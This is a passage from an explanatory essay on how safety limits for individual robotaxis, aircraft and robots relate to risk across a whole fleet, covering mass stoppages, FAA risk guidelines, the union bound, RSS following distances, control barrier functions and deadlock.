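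Each car was doing roughly what its designers intended. The failure came from a help desk that all the cars shared, so tests of one car at a dark intersection would never reveal it. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every ten hours. On average, fewer than two remote workers would be busy, and a team of six would be too small only about 0.2% of the time. But if all 1,000 cars ask at once, the same team can clear only six requests a minute, and the last car waits almost three hours.

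Estimating β for such stalls requires knowing how often cars stall on ordinary days. If a hypothetical fleet had ten ordinary stalls a day, or 3,650 a year, and 1,500 more during a blackout one evening, 29% of the year's stalls would have a common cause. The same calculation made the day before the blackout would have given zero. SFCTA reports that at a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had per car. Without the staffing figure, the city can't work out how large a surge the company could handle.

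The failure in Wuhan had no such obvious trigger. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped at about the same time. Spooky (2026) writes in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* that the traffic police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm and that some passengers were in the cars for up to 90 minutes. Some couldn't open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The cause was still unclear more than a week later. China then paused new robotaxi permits.

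San Francisco had a smaller mass stoppage on 4 July 2026. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes cars stuck near the Presidio, some of which ran out of power and needed towing. No injuries were reported, but *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) says the dead cars blocked traffic for hours. This time the common cause was a traffic jam that kept many cars from their chargers at once.

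### Why crash rates miss mass stoppages

A crash rate per mile barely reflects any of these events, because it includes neither a car that stops without hitting anything nor a patient who waits 40 minutes for an ambulance.

Even a mass failure that did cause crashes could be hard to see in a long record. Ten more injury crashes in one evening would have lowered Waymo's 82% reduction to 81%, and 100 more would have lowered it to 72%. The lower percentage would not show that the 100 crashes happened in one night, or that a city's hospitals had to treat all the victims at once.

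Hours of blocked road, or the largest number of cars stopped at once, would describe a mass stoppage better. An exceedance curve of stoppages by size would show both the ordinary stalls and the rare large ones. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules, approved on 28 April 2026, that require companies to report some of the data these measures need, including immobilised vehicles and miles travelled. Some provisions take effect later than others.

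The California State Assembly paper lists what each immobilisation report must contain, including how many minutes the car was stopped, whether it blocked emergency services, and whether several cars from the same manufacturer were involved at once. The last item comes close to measuring simultaneous failure, but a yes or no doesn't distinguish three cars from 1,500 unless an analyst can match the reports by time and place. An immobilisation also counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely, so a car that waited half an hour for a remote worker's confirmation and then drove on by itself wouldn't qualify. The rule would clearly cover the 63 retrievals in San Francisco but might leave out most of the 1,500 stalls.

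The new rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and operation in bad weather. Limiting a company to 300 cars in one district would not change its crash rate per mile, but a blackout there could stop at most 300 of its cars.

### Recalls that cover every car

Waymo's recalls in 2026 show a different kind of common cause, in which all the cars have the same defect but only a few meet the conditions that reveal it. The flood recall filed with NHTSA covered 3,791 cars but lists a single event, in which the car detected the water and slowed down but still drove in. The construction-zone recall covered 3,871 cars and lists 13 events in which a car entered a work zone, so at most about 0.3% of the recalled cars were involved.

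One event can justify recalling every car, because it shows how the software behaves and every car runs that software. A human driver's mistake in floodwater is much weaker evidence about other drivers. The number of cars with incidents is therefore a poor estimate of how many have the defect.

Shared software also makes a remedy much faster. Waymo applied its flood restrictions to the whole fleet on the day of the incident, two weeks before it filed the recall. According to NHTSA, Waymo began updating cars for construction zones on 16 June and had reached every driverless car by 29 June, faster than anyone could retrain 3,871 human drivers.

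One program can also mean fewer incidents in total. Suppose every new program has one hidden fault, which engineers find and fix after five incidents. A fleet with one program has five incidents before the fix, and a fleet divided among ten programs has 50. Dividing the fleet would limit the damage from one sudden failure but lead to more small ones. The single program has the advantage if faults appear in a few cars at a time, as the construction-zone fault did. If a fault stops every car in the same minute, engineers have no chance to learn from the first few.

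This argument assumes that the fix works, and Waymo's fixes have a mixed record. SFist (2026) reported that, about two weeks after the flood recall, the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. The June update for construction zones didn't prevent the eleven closed-lane incidents of October and November. After California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, the company stopped freeway driving across the country, and Rivers notes that this remains the remedy until Waymo is confident its cars can handle closed lanes.

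The software fix meant to keep Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses is also in doubt. According to NHTSA's recall report from December 2025, all the affected cars had already received the update. Yet Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the regulator has opened an inquiry into whether the update failed, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. The share of cars updated, 100% here, is therefore a poor measure of safety. The incident rate before and after the update is more informative.

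Updates can themselves make cars fail together, since a bad release reaches every car. An operator can limit the damage by sending a release to a small part of the fleet first. If 5% of Waymo's cars ran a new version for a week, they would drive about 195,000 miles. That is enough to notice cars stalling or ignoring a closed lane several times a day. But at the fleet's usual rate, those cars would average only 0.13 injury crashes over that distance, or 0.26 if the new version were twice as dangerous, so the trial would almost certainly miss the difference.

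## Should safety limits protect each person or the total?

A fault in an airliner can expose a few passengers to a high risk or millions of passengers to a tiny one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, checks for both. When a fault turns up in aircraft already in service, engineers estimate the expected harm across the fleet and the risk to one person on board, and compare each figure with its own guideline. If either figure exceeds its guideline, the FAA may issue an airworthiness directive, which requires owners to fix the fault.

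### Two calculations for one fault

The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives the formulas. For a fault that is equally likely at any age, the expected number of deaths in the fleet is

F × U × N × T × C × R × O.

F is how often the fault occurs per flight hour, U is the hours each aircraft flies per day, N is the number of aircraft and T is the number of days until they retire. Multiplied together, these give the number of times the fault should occur. C is the chance that the fault leads to an accident, R is the share of the people on board who die in such an accident, and O is the number on board. Individual risk leaves out the size and life of the fleet:

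F × C × R.

This is the chance, per flight hour, that the fault kills a given person on board.

For aircraft that carry fewer than 150 people, engineers also leave O out of the fleet calculation. They express the result in "weighted events", where an accident that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and one that kills half of them counts as 0.5.

| | Guideline if nobody orders a fix | Guideline while a fix is under way |
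|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk, 150 or more on board | 3 deaths | 3 deaths, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident |
| Fleet risk, fewer than 150 on board | 0.02 weighted events | 0.02 weighted events, or 0.0067 in the same case |
| Individual risk per flight hour | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million (consider urgent action); 1 in 100,000 (no passenger service) |

The two fleet guidelines agree for an aircraft carrying 150 people, because 0.02 weighted events × 150 people = 3 deaths. Small aircraft need their own guideline because three deaths on a cargo plane with a crew of four would be 0.75 weighted events, or three-quarters of a total loss.

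When every flight carries the same risk, the number of weighted events is the individual risk multiplied by the fleet's remaining flight hours, so the two guidelines are equally strict at 0.02 / 10⁻⁷ = 200,000 hours. The fleet guideline is stricter if the fleet has more hours than that left to fly, and the individual guideline is stricter if it has fewer. Ten old aircraft with 20,000 hours left between them could meet the fleet guideline at a risk of one in a million per hour, ten times the individual guideline. At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's robotaxis drive 200,000 hours in about nine days, so if a regulator gave them the same two limits, the fleet limit would be stricter for almost any fault that lasted longer than that.

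Even the individual guideline doesn't limit anyone's yearly risk, because it applies to each hour of flight. At one in 10 million per hour, a passenger who flies ten hours a year has a yearly risk of one in a million, while a pilot who flies 800 hours has a risk of one in 12,500.

### Passing one test and failing the other

The handbook gives the example of a fault in a fictional airliner that carries 78 people. A part in the entertainment system has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, and one of those short circuits burned through the part's case. The engineer judges that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrollable fire, and that 90% of such fires would bring the aircraft down. C is therefore 1/9 × 1/20 × 0.9 = 0.005. In past crashes of this kind, 68% of those on board died.

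The individual risk is 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.005 × 0.68, or about 3.5 in a billion per flight hour, which is 1/28 of the guideline. But the fleet, with an average of 335 aircraft flying 2.1 hours a day for 33 years, will fly about 8.5 million hours. That gives a fleet risk of 0.03 weighted events, 50% above the guideline of 0.02. The handbook therefore concludes that the fault appears to warrant a mandatory fix, even though the risk to each passenger is small. The fix would take about two years on average, and the fleet risk over that time is only 0.003, so the aircraft can keep flying in the meantime.

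The choice of unit matters. Expressed in deaths, the same fleet risk is 2.3, which would meet the guideline of three if the aircraft were large enough for it to apply.

### Which flights count

Engineers often calculate individual risk from the average flight, but the FAA tells them to use a higher figure when they know of conditions that make some flights more dangerous, such as a hidden failure, the aircraft's loading or the weather. If some aircraft in the fleet have a higher risk because of where or how they fly, their figure becomes the individual risk for the whole analysis. For components that wear out, engineers use the failure rate of the oldest aircraft at retirement, according to a National Academies review of the method.

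In the handbook's second example, the individual risk is about 13 times the average. Three ageing cargo aircraft have cracks in their wings, and the fleet risk for all 53 aircraft that could develop them is 0.16 weighted events. The fleet has roughly one million flight hours left, so the average is about 0.16 deaths per person per million flight hours. The individual risk, based on the oldest aircraft, is 2.1 per million.

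When engineers look for dangerous flights, they may count a combination of conditions only if it is expected to occur on at least ten actual future flights. This rules out worst cases that will probably never happen, but it also makes each passenger's protection depend on the size of the fleet. If two independent conditions each affect one flight in 1,000, they coincide on one in a million. The combination would count for a fleet with 20 million flights ahead, because it would occur on 20 of them. It wouldn't count for a fleet with five million, although the passengers on the five affected flights would be in just as much danger.

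All these guidelines come from a draft that the FAA published for comment in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from MARPA, a trade association for makers of replacement aircraft parts. The accompanying policy statement, the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, would replace a 2011 policy. It was still marked as a draft in November 2025, and it is unclear whether the FAA has adopted it since.

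The draft's cargo example also needs correcting. It accepts a repair programme with a fleet risk of 0.035 because it uses a guideline of 0.04, but the handbook's table gives 0.02, so the programme would fail. Neither figure binds the FAA. A review board decides and can consider other factors, although risk is supposed to come first.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. In November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond, and in early December it completed a TARAM analysis.

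The FAA's analysis predicted that, without a software fix, the Boeing 737 MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people, according to the US House transportation committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). That is almost 1,000 times the guideline of three deaths in the current draft. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

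A lifetime total of 2,900 deaths can include only a small risk over the next few months, because most of the flying lay decades ahead. Boeing had orders for about 5,000 of the aircraft, but fewer than 400 were in service. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 5,000 aircraft flying for 30 years each, those 400 together would have had about a 1.5% chance of a crash during the four and a half months between the two accidents. At 193 deaths per crash, that is about three expected deaths. This rough estimate is close to the draft's ordinary guideline for the period of a fix, but three times the guideline for preventing a second catastrophic accident.

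A crash with a 1.5% chance can still happen, but the second accident suggests the estimate was too low. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said at a hearing in December 2019 that the analysis had assumed 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds. If only 90 out of 100 had done so, every figure above would have been ten times higher.

### Uncertain estimates

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, criticised this reliance on best estimates in *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). They found that the FAA compared a single figure with each guideline and did not fully assess how wrong that figure might be. Engineers sometimes tested the effect of changing one input, but not the combined effect of several uncertain ones.

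In the entertainment-system example, nine short circuits are compatible with a true rate between about half and twice the observed one. That uncertainty alone puts the fleet risk anywhere from 0.014 to 0.057 weighted events, on both sides of the guideline. The burn-through rate is even less certain, since one case in nine has a 95% interval from 0.3% to 48%. The chance of a fire is an engineer's guess, given as one in 20 in the text but one in four on the accompanying worksheet. The worksheet's figure would raise the fleet risk to 0.15.

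The Academies recommended a written procedure for dealing with such uncertainty. The 2025 draft suggests testing other assumptions when a result is above two thirds of a guideline, but it recommends varying only one or two inputs and warns that setting them all to their worst values would give an unrealistic picture. The warning is fair, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a simulation that drew every uncertain input at random would seldom give them all bad values at once and would show how often the total exceeded the guideline.

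The National Academies also found no documented independent review of the analyses, and no guidance on when to add up the risks of different faults in the same type of aircraft. Ten faults with a fleet risk of 0.015 each would all pass, even though their risks would total 0.15. This lack of guidance also weakens the individual test, because each passenger is exposed to all ten faults.

### Flights that begin with a hidden failure

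The FAA also limits risk before a new type of aircraft enters service, usually measuring it as an average. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure is expected to occur over the lives of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flight hours. For a catastrophic failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, this average must be on the order of one in a billion or less. Also, no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

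Catastrophes therefore usually require at least two failures, and the first can be latent, meaning that nothing reveals it when it happens. A backup valve might stick months before the main valve fails. If q is the chance that a flight begins with the hidden failure already present, and r is the hourly chance of the second failure, the average risk is about q × r. Very different designs can have the same average:

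| Chance that the hidden failure is present (q) | Hourly risk on those flights (r) | Average hourly risk | Allowed since 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | No, the hidden failure is too common |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | No, the affected flights are too dangerous |

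With the last design, a ten-hour flight that began with the hidden failure would have a one in 1,000 chance of disaster.

The new limits come from the FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024 for manufacturers seeking approval of new designs. It covers catastrophes caused by two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding protection is impractical. When one hidden failure is present, the remaining risk must average no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour. The combined probability of the hidden failures that could turn a given second failure into a catastrophe must not exceed one in 1,000. The one-in-a-billion average limit still applies.

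The FAA had proposed applying the one-in-1,000 limit much more widely, including to hidden failures that would cause harm only in combination with several others. The electronics company Garmin objected that this could be burdensome regardless of how many further failures a disaster required. The FAA then kept the limit as a requirement only for the two-failure cases and moved the wider limit into its guidance as one way to comply. This change also brought the rule closer to Europe's.

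The protection is still modest, since a flight with a hidden failure may be 10,000 times as dangerous as the permitted average. But it prevents a manufacturer from justifying extreme danger on a few flights on the grounds that such flights are rare. A robotaxi company could apply the same test to cars that start the day with an undetected failure in a backup brake or sensor.

### When the danger moves to other people

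The FAA's individual guideline protects people on board. Deaths on the ground enter the calculation through R, but people on the ground have no separate limit. This matters little for airliners, where nearly all the victims are usually on board, but a robotaxi can be safer for its passengers and more dangerous for pedestrians.

Koopman and Widen argue that fewer deaths overall are not enough if the remaining risk falls on a vulnerable group. In their thought experiment, automated vehicles cut road deaths by 50%, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that people would accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, despite the 900 lives saved. A European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles likewise recommends that no category of road user should face a higher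 risk than before.

A group's share of the deaths can rise without its risk rising. If a new fleet cut occupant deaths from 90 to 40 and left pedestrian deaths at 10, pedestrians would go from 10% of the victims to 20% but be no worse off. The European recommendation would allow this, but it would not allow pedestrian deaths to rise to 20, even though the total would still fall from 100 to 60. It would also rule out the school-bus case, unless just as many children were already dying around school buses.

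The main reply is that delaying automated vehicles also leads to deaths. Koopman and Widen attribute this reply to a 2017 report in which Kalra and Groves argued for introducing the vehicles as soon as they are measurably safer than human drivers, even if only by 10%. In a country with 10,000 road deaths a year, a fleet that did all the driving and was 10% safer would save 1,000 lives a year, so a five-year delay would lead to 5,000 more deaths. The people who would die during the delay are as real as the children in the thought experiment, although nobody can name them in advance.

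The reply is strongest against demands for near-perfect safety. It is weaker for early fleets, which do a tiny share of the driving and have too few miles to show a 10% reduction in deaths. It is also weak when the danger has a specific cause that the operator can remove. If a company's cars endangered children near school buses, it could keep the cars off bus routes at school times while it fixed the software, and most of the overall benefit would remain. If no such restriction were possible, the choice would be much harder, and I don't think a fall in the total would be enough to decide it.

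A rule that no group may be worse off also depends on how the regulator defines the groups. There are good reasons to count children, cyclists, wheelchair users and road workers separately, but adding groups leaves fewer crashes to count in each. If a regulator tested 20 groups independently, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% even if the fleet had made no group worse off. The regulator would do better to choose a few groups in advance and investigate any apparent increase in crashes than to ban the fleet automatically.

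### Equal risks and catastrophes

Limits on individual risk favour spreading danger evenly, and many people also want to avoid accidents that kill a large number at once. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that these two preferences conflict if a regulator judges outcomes only by the number of deaths and people's risks are independent.

The smallest example has two people and two plans, each with one expected death. Under the first plan, Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe. Under the second, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The second plan is fairer, but it carries a 25% chance that both die, which can't happen under the first.

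The general argument is short. If two people have independent risks of p₁ and p₂, the chance that both die is p₁p₂, and the chance that neither dies is 1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁p₂. Making the risks more equal without changing their sum increases p₁p₂. Both chances therefore rise by the same amount, and the chance of exactly one death falls by twice that amount. With u(n) as the value a regulator gives to an outcome with n deaths, always preferring the more equal risks requires

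u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1).

Avoiding catastrophes means preferring one certain death to an even chance of none or two. This preference requires the opposite inequality, and no function u can satisfy both inequalities.

The conflict is slight, however, when accidents are rare and independent. If each agent in the invented fleets A and B had its own regular passenger, and each incident killed one passenger, fleet A would spread the risk over 1,000 people and fleet B would place it all on ten. Sharing the risk equally would raise the chance of five or more deaths in a year from 0.16% to only 0.36%. A common cause of failure matters far more. A limit on individual risk would treat fleet A the same as fleet C, whose agents all fail together, so a regulator who wants to avoid catastrophes needs a separate limit on large accidents, such as a line on an exceedance curve.

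When risks are not independent, people can face equal risks while the number of deaths stays limited. A coin toss that decided whether Ann or Bob died would give each a 50% risk and never kill both. Similarly, fleet B's operator could rotate its 1,000 passengers through all the cars, so that each spent equal time in the ten dangerous ones. Everyone would have the same risk, and the fleet would still have at most ten incidents a year. Repairing the ten cars would be better, but the example shows that fairness to passengers and the risk of a bad year can be separate problems.

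### The average person and the worst-off person

The choice between total and individual limits resembles a dispute between the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. Both asked what people would choose if they didn't know their position in society. Harsanyi argued that they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest average welfare. Rawls argued that they would give priority to the worst-off, although he was writing about the basic institutions of society, not accident risks.

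A city of one million people might have to choose between two robotaxi plans. The first gives everyone a yearly risk of death of two in a million, so the city can expect two deaths a year. The second gives 990,000 people a risk of one in a million and the 10,000 people who live near the depot a risk of 50 in a million, for a total of about 1.5 expected deaths a year. If the harm of a risk is proportional to its size, the second plan is better by Harsanyi's reasoning, while the first is better under a rule that protects the worst-off.

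Each approach causes a problem when used alone. Minimising the average risk sets no limit on the danger a few people may have to bear for everyone else's benefit. Harsanyi objected that always putting the worst-off first would mean rejecting a huge benefit to everyone else to spare one person a trivial loss.

The FAA's two guidelines avoid both extremes. They limit the total risk and set a ceiling on individual risk, but they don't require engineers to keep reducing the highest individual risk once it is below the ceiling. A regulator could accept the plan with fewer deaths if the ceiling were 100 in a million, but would have to protect the people near the depot if it were ten in a million. Neither theory determines where the ceiling should be, and the FAA doesn't derive its guidelines from a theory either. It explains only that they reflect its risk-management policies as far as possible.

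## Does a guarantee for every agent make the group safe?

Even if each of 1,000 agents has at most a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the group can still have a failure almost every year. If the agents fail independently and each is at the 1% limit, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%. A per-agent guarantee limits each agent's risk, while a joint guarantee limits the chance that any agent in the group fails. To derive a joint guarantee from per-agent guarantees, an engineer has to know how the agents' failures overlap, or use a bound that holds however they overlap.

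### The union bound

Let X be the number of agents that fail in a year. X is at least 1 whenever any agent fails and never falls below zero, so the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the average of X. That average is the sum of the agents' separate risks, whether or not they fail independently. Therefore

P(at least one agent fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N.

This is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. To keep the chance of any failure among 1,000 agents below 1%, a limit of 1% / 1,000 = 0.001% for each agent always suffices. A looser limit may also work, depending on the overlap:

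| How the failures overlap | Highest equal limit per agent | Expected failures a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same year | 0.001% | 0.01 |
| Independent | 0.001005% | 0.01 |
| All the agents fail together | 1% | 10 |

The bound is almost exact for independent agents, but 1,000 times too strict for agents that always fail together. Relaxing the limit because failures are correlated would still be a bad idea for most fleets. If the limit were 1% per agent each year, a fleet whose agents always fail together would pass the joint test and lose all 1,000 agents about once a century. A limit of 0.001% per agent also keeps the yearly chance of losing the whole fleet to at most 0.001%, because losing every agent can't be more likely than losing any one of them.

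The bound overestimates risk by more when engineers apply it to the successive moments of one robot's journey. A robot that has hit a wall is often still against the wall a moment later, so adding up the risk at each moment counts one collision several times. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) compares the bound with an exact calculation and finds that the bound makes plans more cautious than necessary. But separate limits are easier to work with, as *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) explains, and recent controllers such as the one in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still rely on the bound.

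### Dividing the allowance unequally

The separate limits don't have to be equal as long as they add up to no more than the joint limit. In *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, Ono and Williams (2009) use this freedom, which they call risk allocation, to improve a team's performance. In their example, one uncrewed aircraft drops water on a forest fire while another watches the fire, and losing either one ends the mission. The team may accept a 0.1% chance of losing an aircraft. Both aircraft work better at low altitude, where the risk is higher, but the water tanker gains more from flying low, so it should get most of the allowed risk.

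As an invented example, suppose the 0.1% is divided into ten units of 0.01%, and that with an allowance of Δ units, caution delays the tanker by 160/Δ minutes and the scout by 10/Δ minutes. Giving each aircraft five units makes the total delay 32 + 2 = 34 minutes. Giving the tanker eight units and the scout two reduces it to 20 + 5 = 25 minutes, and by the union bound, the chance of losing an aircraft is still at most 0.1%.

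To find the best split, Ono and Williams put a price p on risk. Each aircraft chooses the allowance Δᵢ that minimises Jᵢ(Δᵢ) + pΔᵢ, its own cost plus the price of its risk. The price goes up if the allowances add up to more than the ten units available, and down if they add up to less. In this example it settles at 2.5 minutes per unit, where a little more risk would save either aircraft the same amount of time. In simulations with eight agents, this method took 37.5 seconds, compared with 318.5 seconds for one central calculation. It assumes that no agent's constraints depend on another agent, so it doesn't account for the two aircraft getting in each other's way.

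*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) describes a planner that finds collision-free routes for five or ten simulated agents sharing one risk budget. The planner moves risk allowances between agents when one of them can't find a route. When the agents' shares were equal and fixed in advance, it never succeeded. The tightest budget tested was the smallest total that the safest set of routes required, so equal shares could work at that budget only if every agent needed exactly the same amount. When the planner could change the shares, starting with equal ones worked about as well as starting with a more elaborate split. However, the budget limits a learned score for how close the agents come to obstacles, so staying within it doesn't limit the probability of a crash.

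Unequal shares are easy to accept for aircraft with nobody on board. If the agents carried passengers, the same method would expose whichever passengers could save the most time to the most danger. Parimi and Williams suggest reducing the whole budget if one agent's plan looks too aggressive, but that also slows the agents whose plans were fine. A separate ceiling for each agent, like the FAA's individual guideline, is more direct. With a ceiling of six units in the fire example, the best split is six and four, and the delay rises from 25 minutes to about 29.

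### The safe following distance

Some per-agent guarantees rule out a kind of failure altogether, on stated assumptions, instead of limiting its probability. The best-known one for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. No design can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, since a car surrounded by traffic can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, and that nobody crashes if everyone follows the rules.

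The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

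When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes, braking until the gap is safe again. The proof that it never hits the car in front covers one dangerous period at a time. Each period begins with a gap just long enough for the required response, so it ends without a collision, either with a safe gap or with the rear car stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the following-distance rules in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

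A car in traffic has to do this for many neighbours at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules so that each neighbour only adds an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the strictest limit. If the rules also told a car to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. They also add rules for sideways movement and prove that no cars collide on a multi-lane road if all of them follow the rules.

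The proof depends on what each car assumes about the others. A larger b_max covers more real drivers but requires a longer gap. If a car assumed the one ahead could stop instantly, the safe gap in the example would grow from 29 to 54 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what a driver may reasonably expect of other people.

RSS also doesn't hold a car responsible if a pedestrian facing a red light steps into the road too late for the car to stop. A fleet could therefore follow RSS perfectly and still kill people, so its compliance record can't replace its injury rate as a measure of safety.

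### Sharing the duty to avoid a collision

Robots often use control barrier functions, which keep a system inside a set of safe states. An engineer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, the controller must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh³,

where γ is a positive constant. This lets h fall quickly while the system is far from danger but more and more slowly as it approaches the boundary. With γ = 1, h may fall by up to 8 a second when it is 2, by up to 0.125 when it is 0.5, and not at all when it is zero. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, provided that the controller responds smoothly enough and always has a permitted action available.

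For two robots, Wang and colleagues choose

h = √(2(Aᵢ + Aⱼ)(D − D_s)) − c.

Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the robots' maximum braking rates, D is the distance between them, D_s is the distance they must keep and c is their closing speed. The square root is the highest closing speed from which they could still stop in time if both braked fully. If an agile robot can brake at 3 metres per second squared and a heavy one at 1, and they are 2 metres farther apart than they must be, that speed is √(2 × (3 + 1) × 2) = 4 metres per second. At a closing speed of 3 metres per second, h is 4 − 3 = 1, so the pair is safe.

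Wang and colleagues divide the work according to ability. At any moment the condition on h gives a highest permitted acceleration of the robots towards each other, B, which is negative if they must brake. If uᵢ and uⱼ are their accelerations towards each other, one way to split the duty is

uᵢ ≤ B × Aᵢ / (Aᵢ + Aⱼ) and uⱼ ≤ B × Aⱼ / (Aᵢ + Aⱼ).

Adding the two limits gives uᵢ + uⱼ ≤ B, so the pair is safe if each robot obeys its own limit. When they must brake by a total of 2 metres per second squared, the agile robot brakes by at least 1.5 and the heavy one by at least 0.5. Each robot chooses the allowed acceleration closest to the one it had planned.

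A robot in a crowd has a separate constraint for each neighbour, and its brakes may not be strong enough to satisfy them all. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) addresses both this problem and how to divide responsibility among the robots. In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025), robots bid for the constraints they will enforce, so each handles fewer but the group still covers them all. This saves computation, but if only one robot of a pair is responsible for keeping them apart, a fault in that robot leaves both unprotected. Engineers can also build barrier functions into learned controllers, as Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) do in *HMARL-CBF*.

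### When another agent breaks the assumptions

Suppose the front car in the RSS example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed maximum of 8. The rear car followed every rule and kept a gap of 29 metres, but it needed 34. If it responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the rules allow, it hits the stationary front car at about 7 metres per second, or 16 mph.

The two robots depend on each other even more. If the agile robot's software freezes and it keeps moving at the same speed, the heavy robot needs 4.5 metres to reduce the closing speed from 3 to zero, but it has only 2 metres. The heavy robot's guarantee was sound, but it depended on the agile robot doing most of the braking.

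Weather can make an assumption false for many agents at once. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that variable and uncertain road conditions make it hard to use RSS to prove that cars are safe without making them too cautious. If a wet patch cuts the rear car's braking from 5 to 3 metres per second squared while the front car is on dry road, the safe gap doubles to 59 metres. If a fleet misjudges the wet road, every car in it will keep the wrong gap.

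A guarantee that depends on everyone complying also becomes weaker as the group grows. If each of 1,000 drivers independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule in a given hour, all of them comply in only 37% of hours, and the theorem that nobody collides doesn't apply in the rest. Most violations still don't cause a crash, and RSS requires a car to make up for another driver's mistake if it can do so without causing a second crash.

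### When everyone stops

Two identical robots meet head-on in a corridor too narrow for them to pass. Their barrier function slows them until they stop at the required distance from each other. Each still plans to go forward, but the permitted action closest to that plan is to stay still, so the robots avoid a collision but never reach their goals.

Engineers call this deadlock. Grover, Liu and Sycara prove in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) that such states exist for robots with barrier functions and lie on the boundary of the safe set. In these states, the pull towards each robot's goal balances the push away from its neighbours. They also find that the analysis becomes roughly exponentially harder as robots are added. In *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022), they conclude that deadlock happens because the controllers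 preserve safety when it is about to fail.

Whether a deadlock is harmless depends on where it happens. Two stalled robots in an empty corridor only delay a delivery, but the Waymo cars that stopped at dark signals in San Francisco got in the way of an ambulance and fire crews. Barrier functions usually treat standing still as safe in either place.

### When no agent's rules mention the harm

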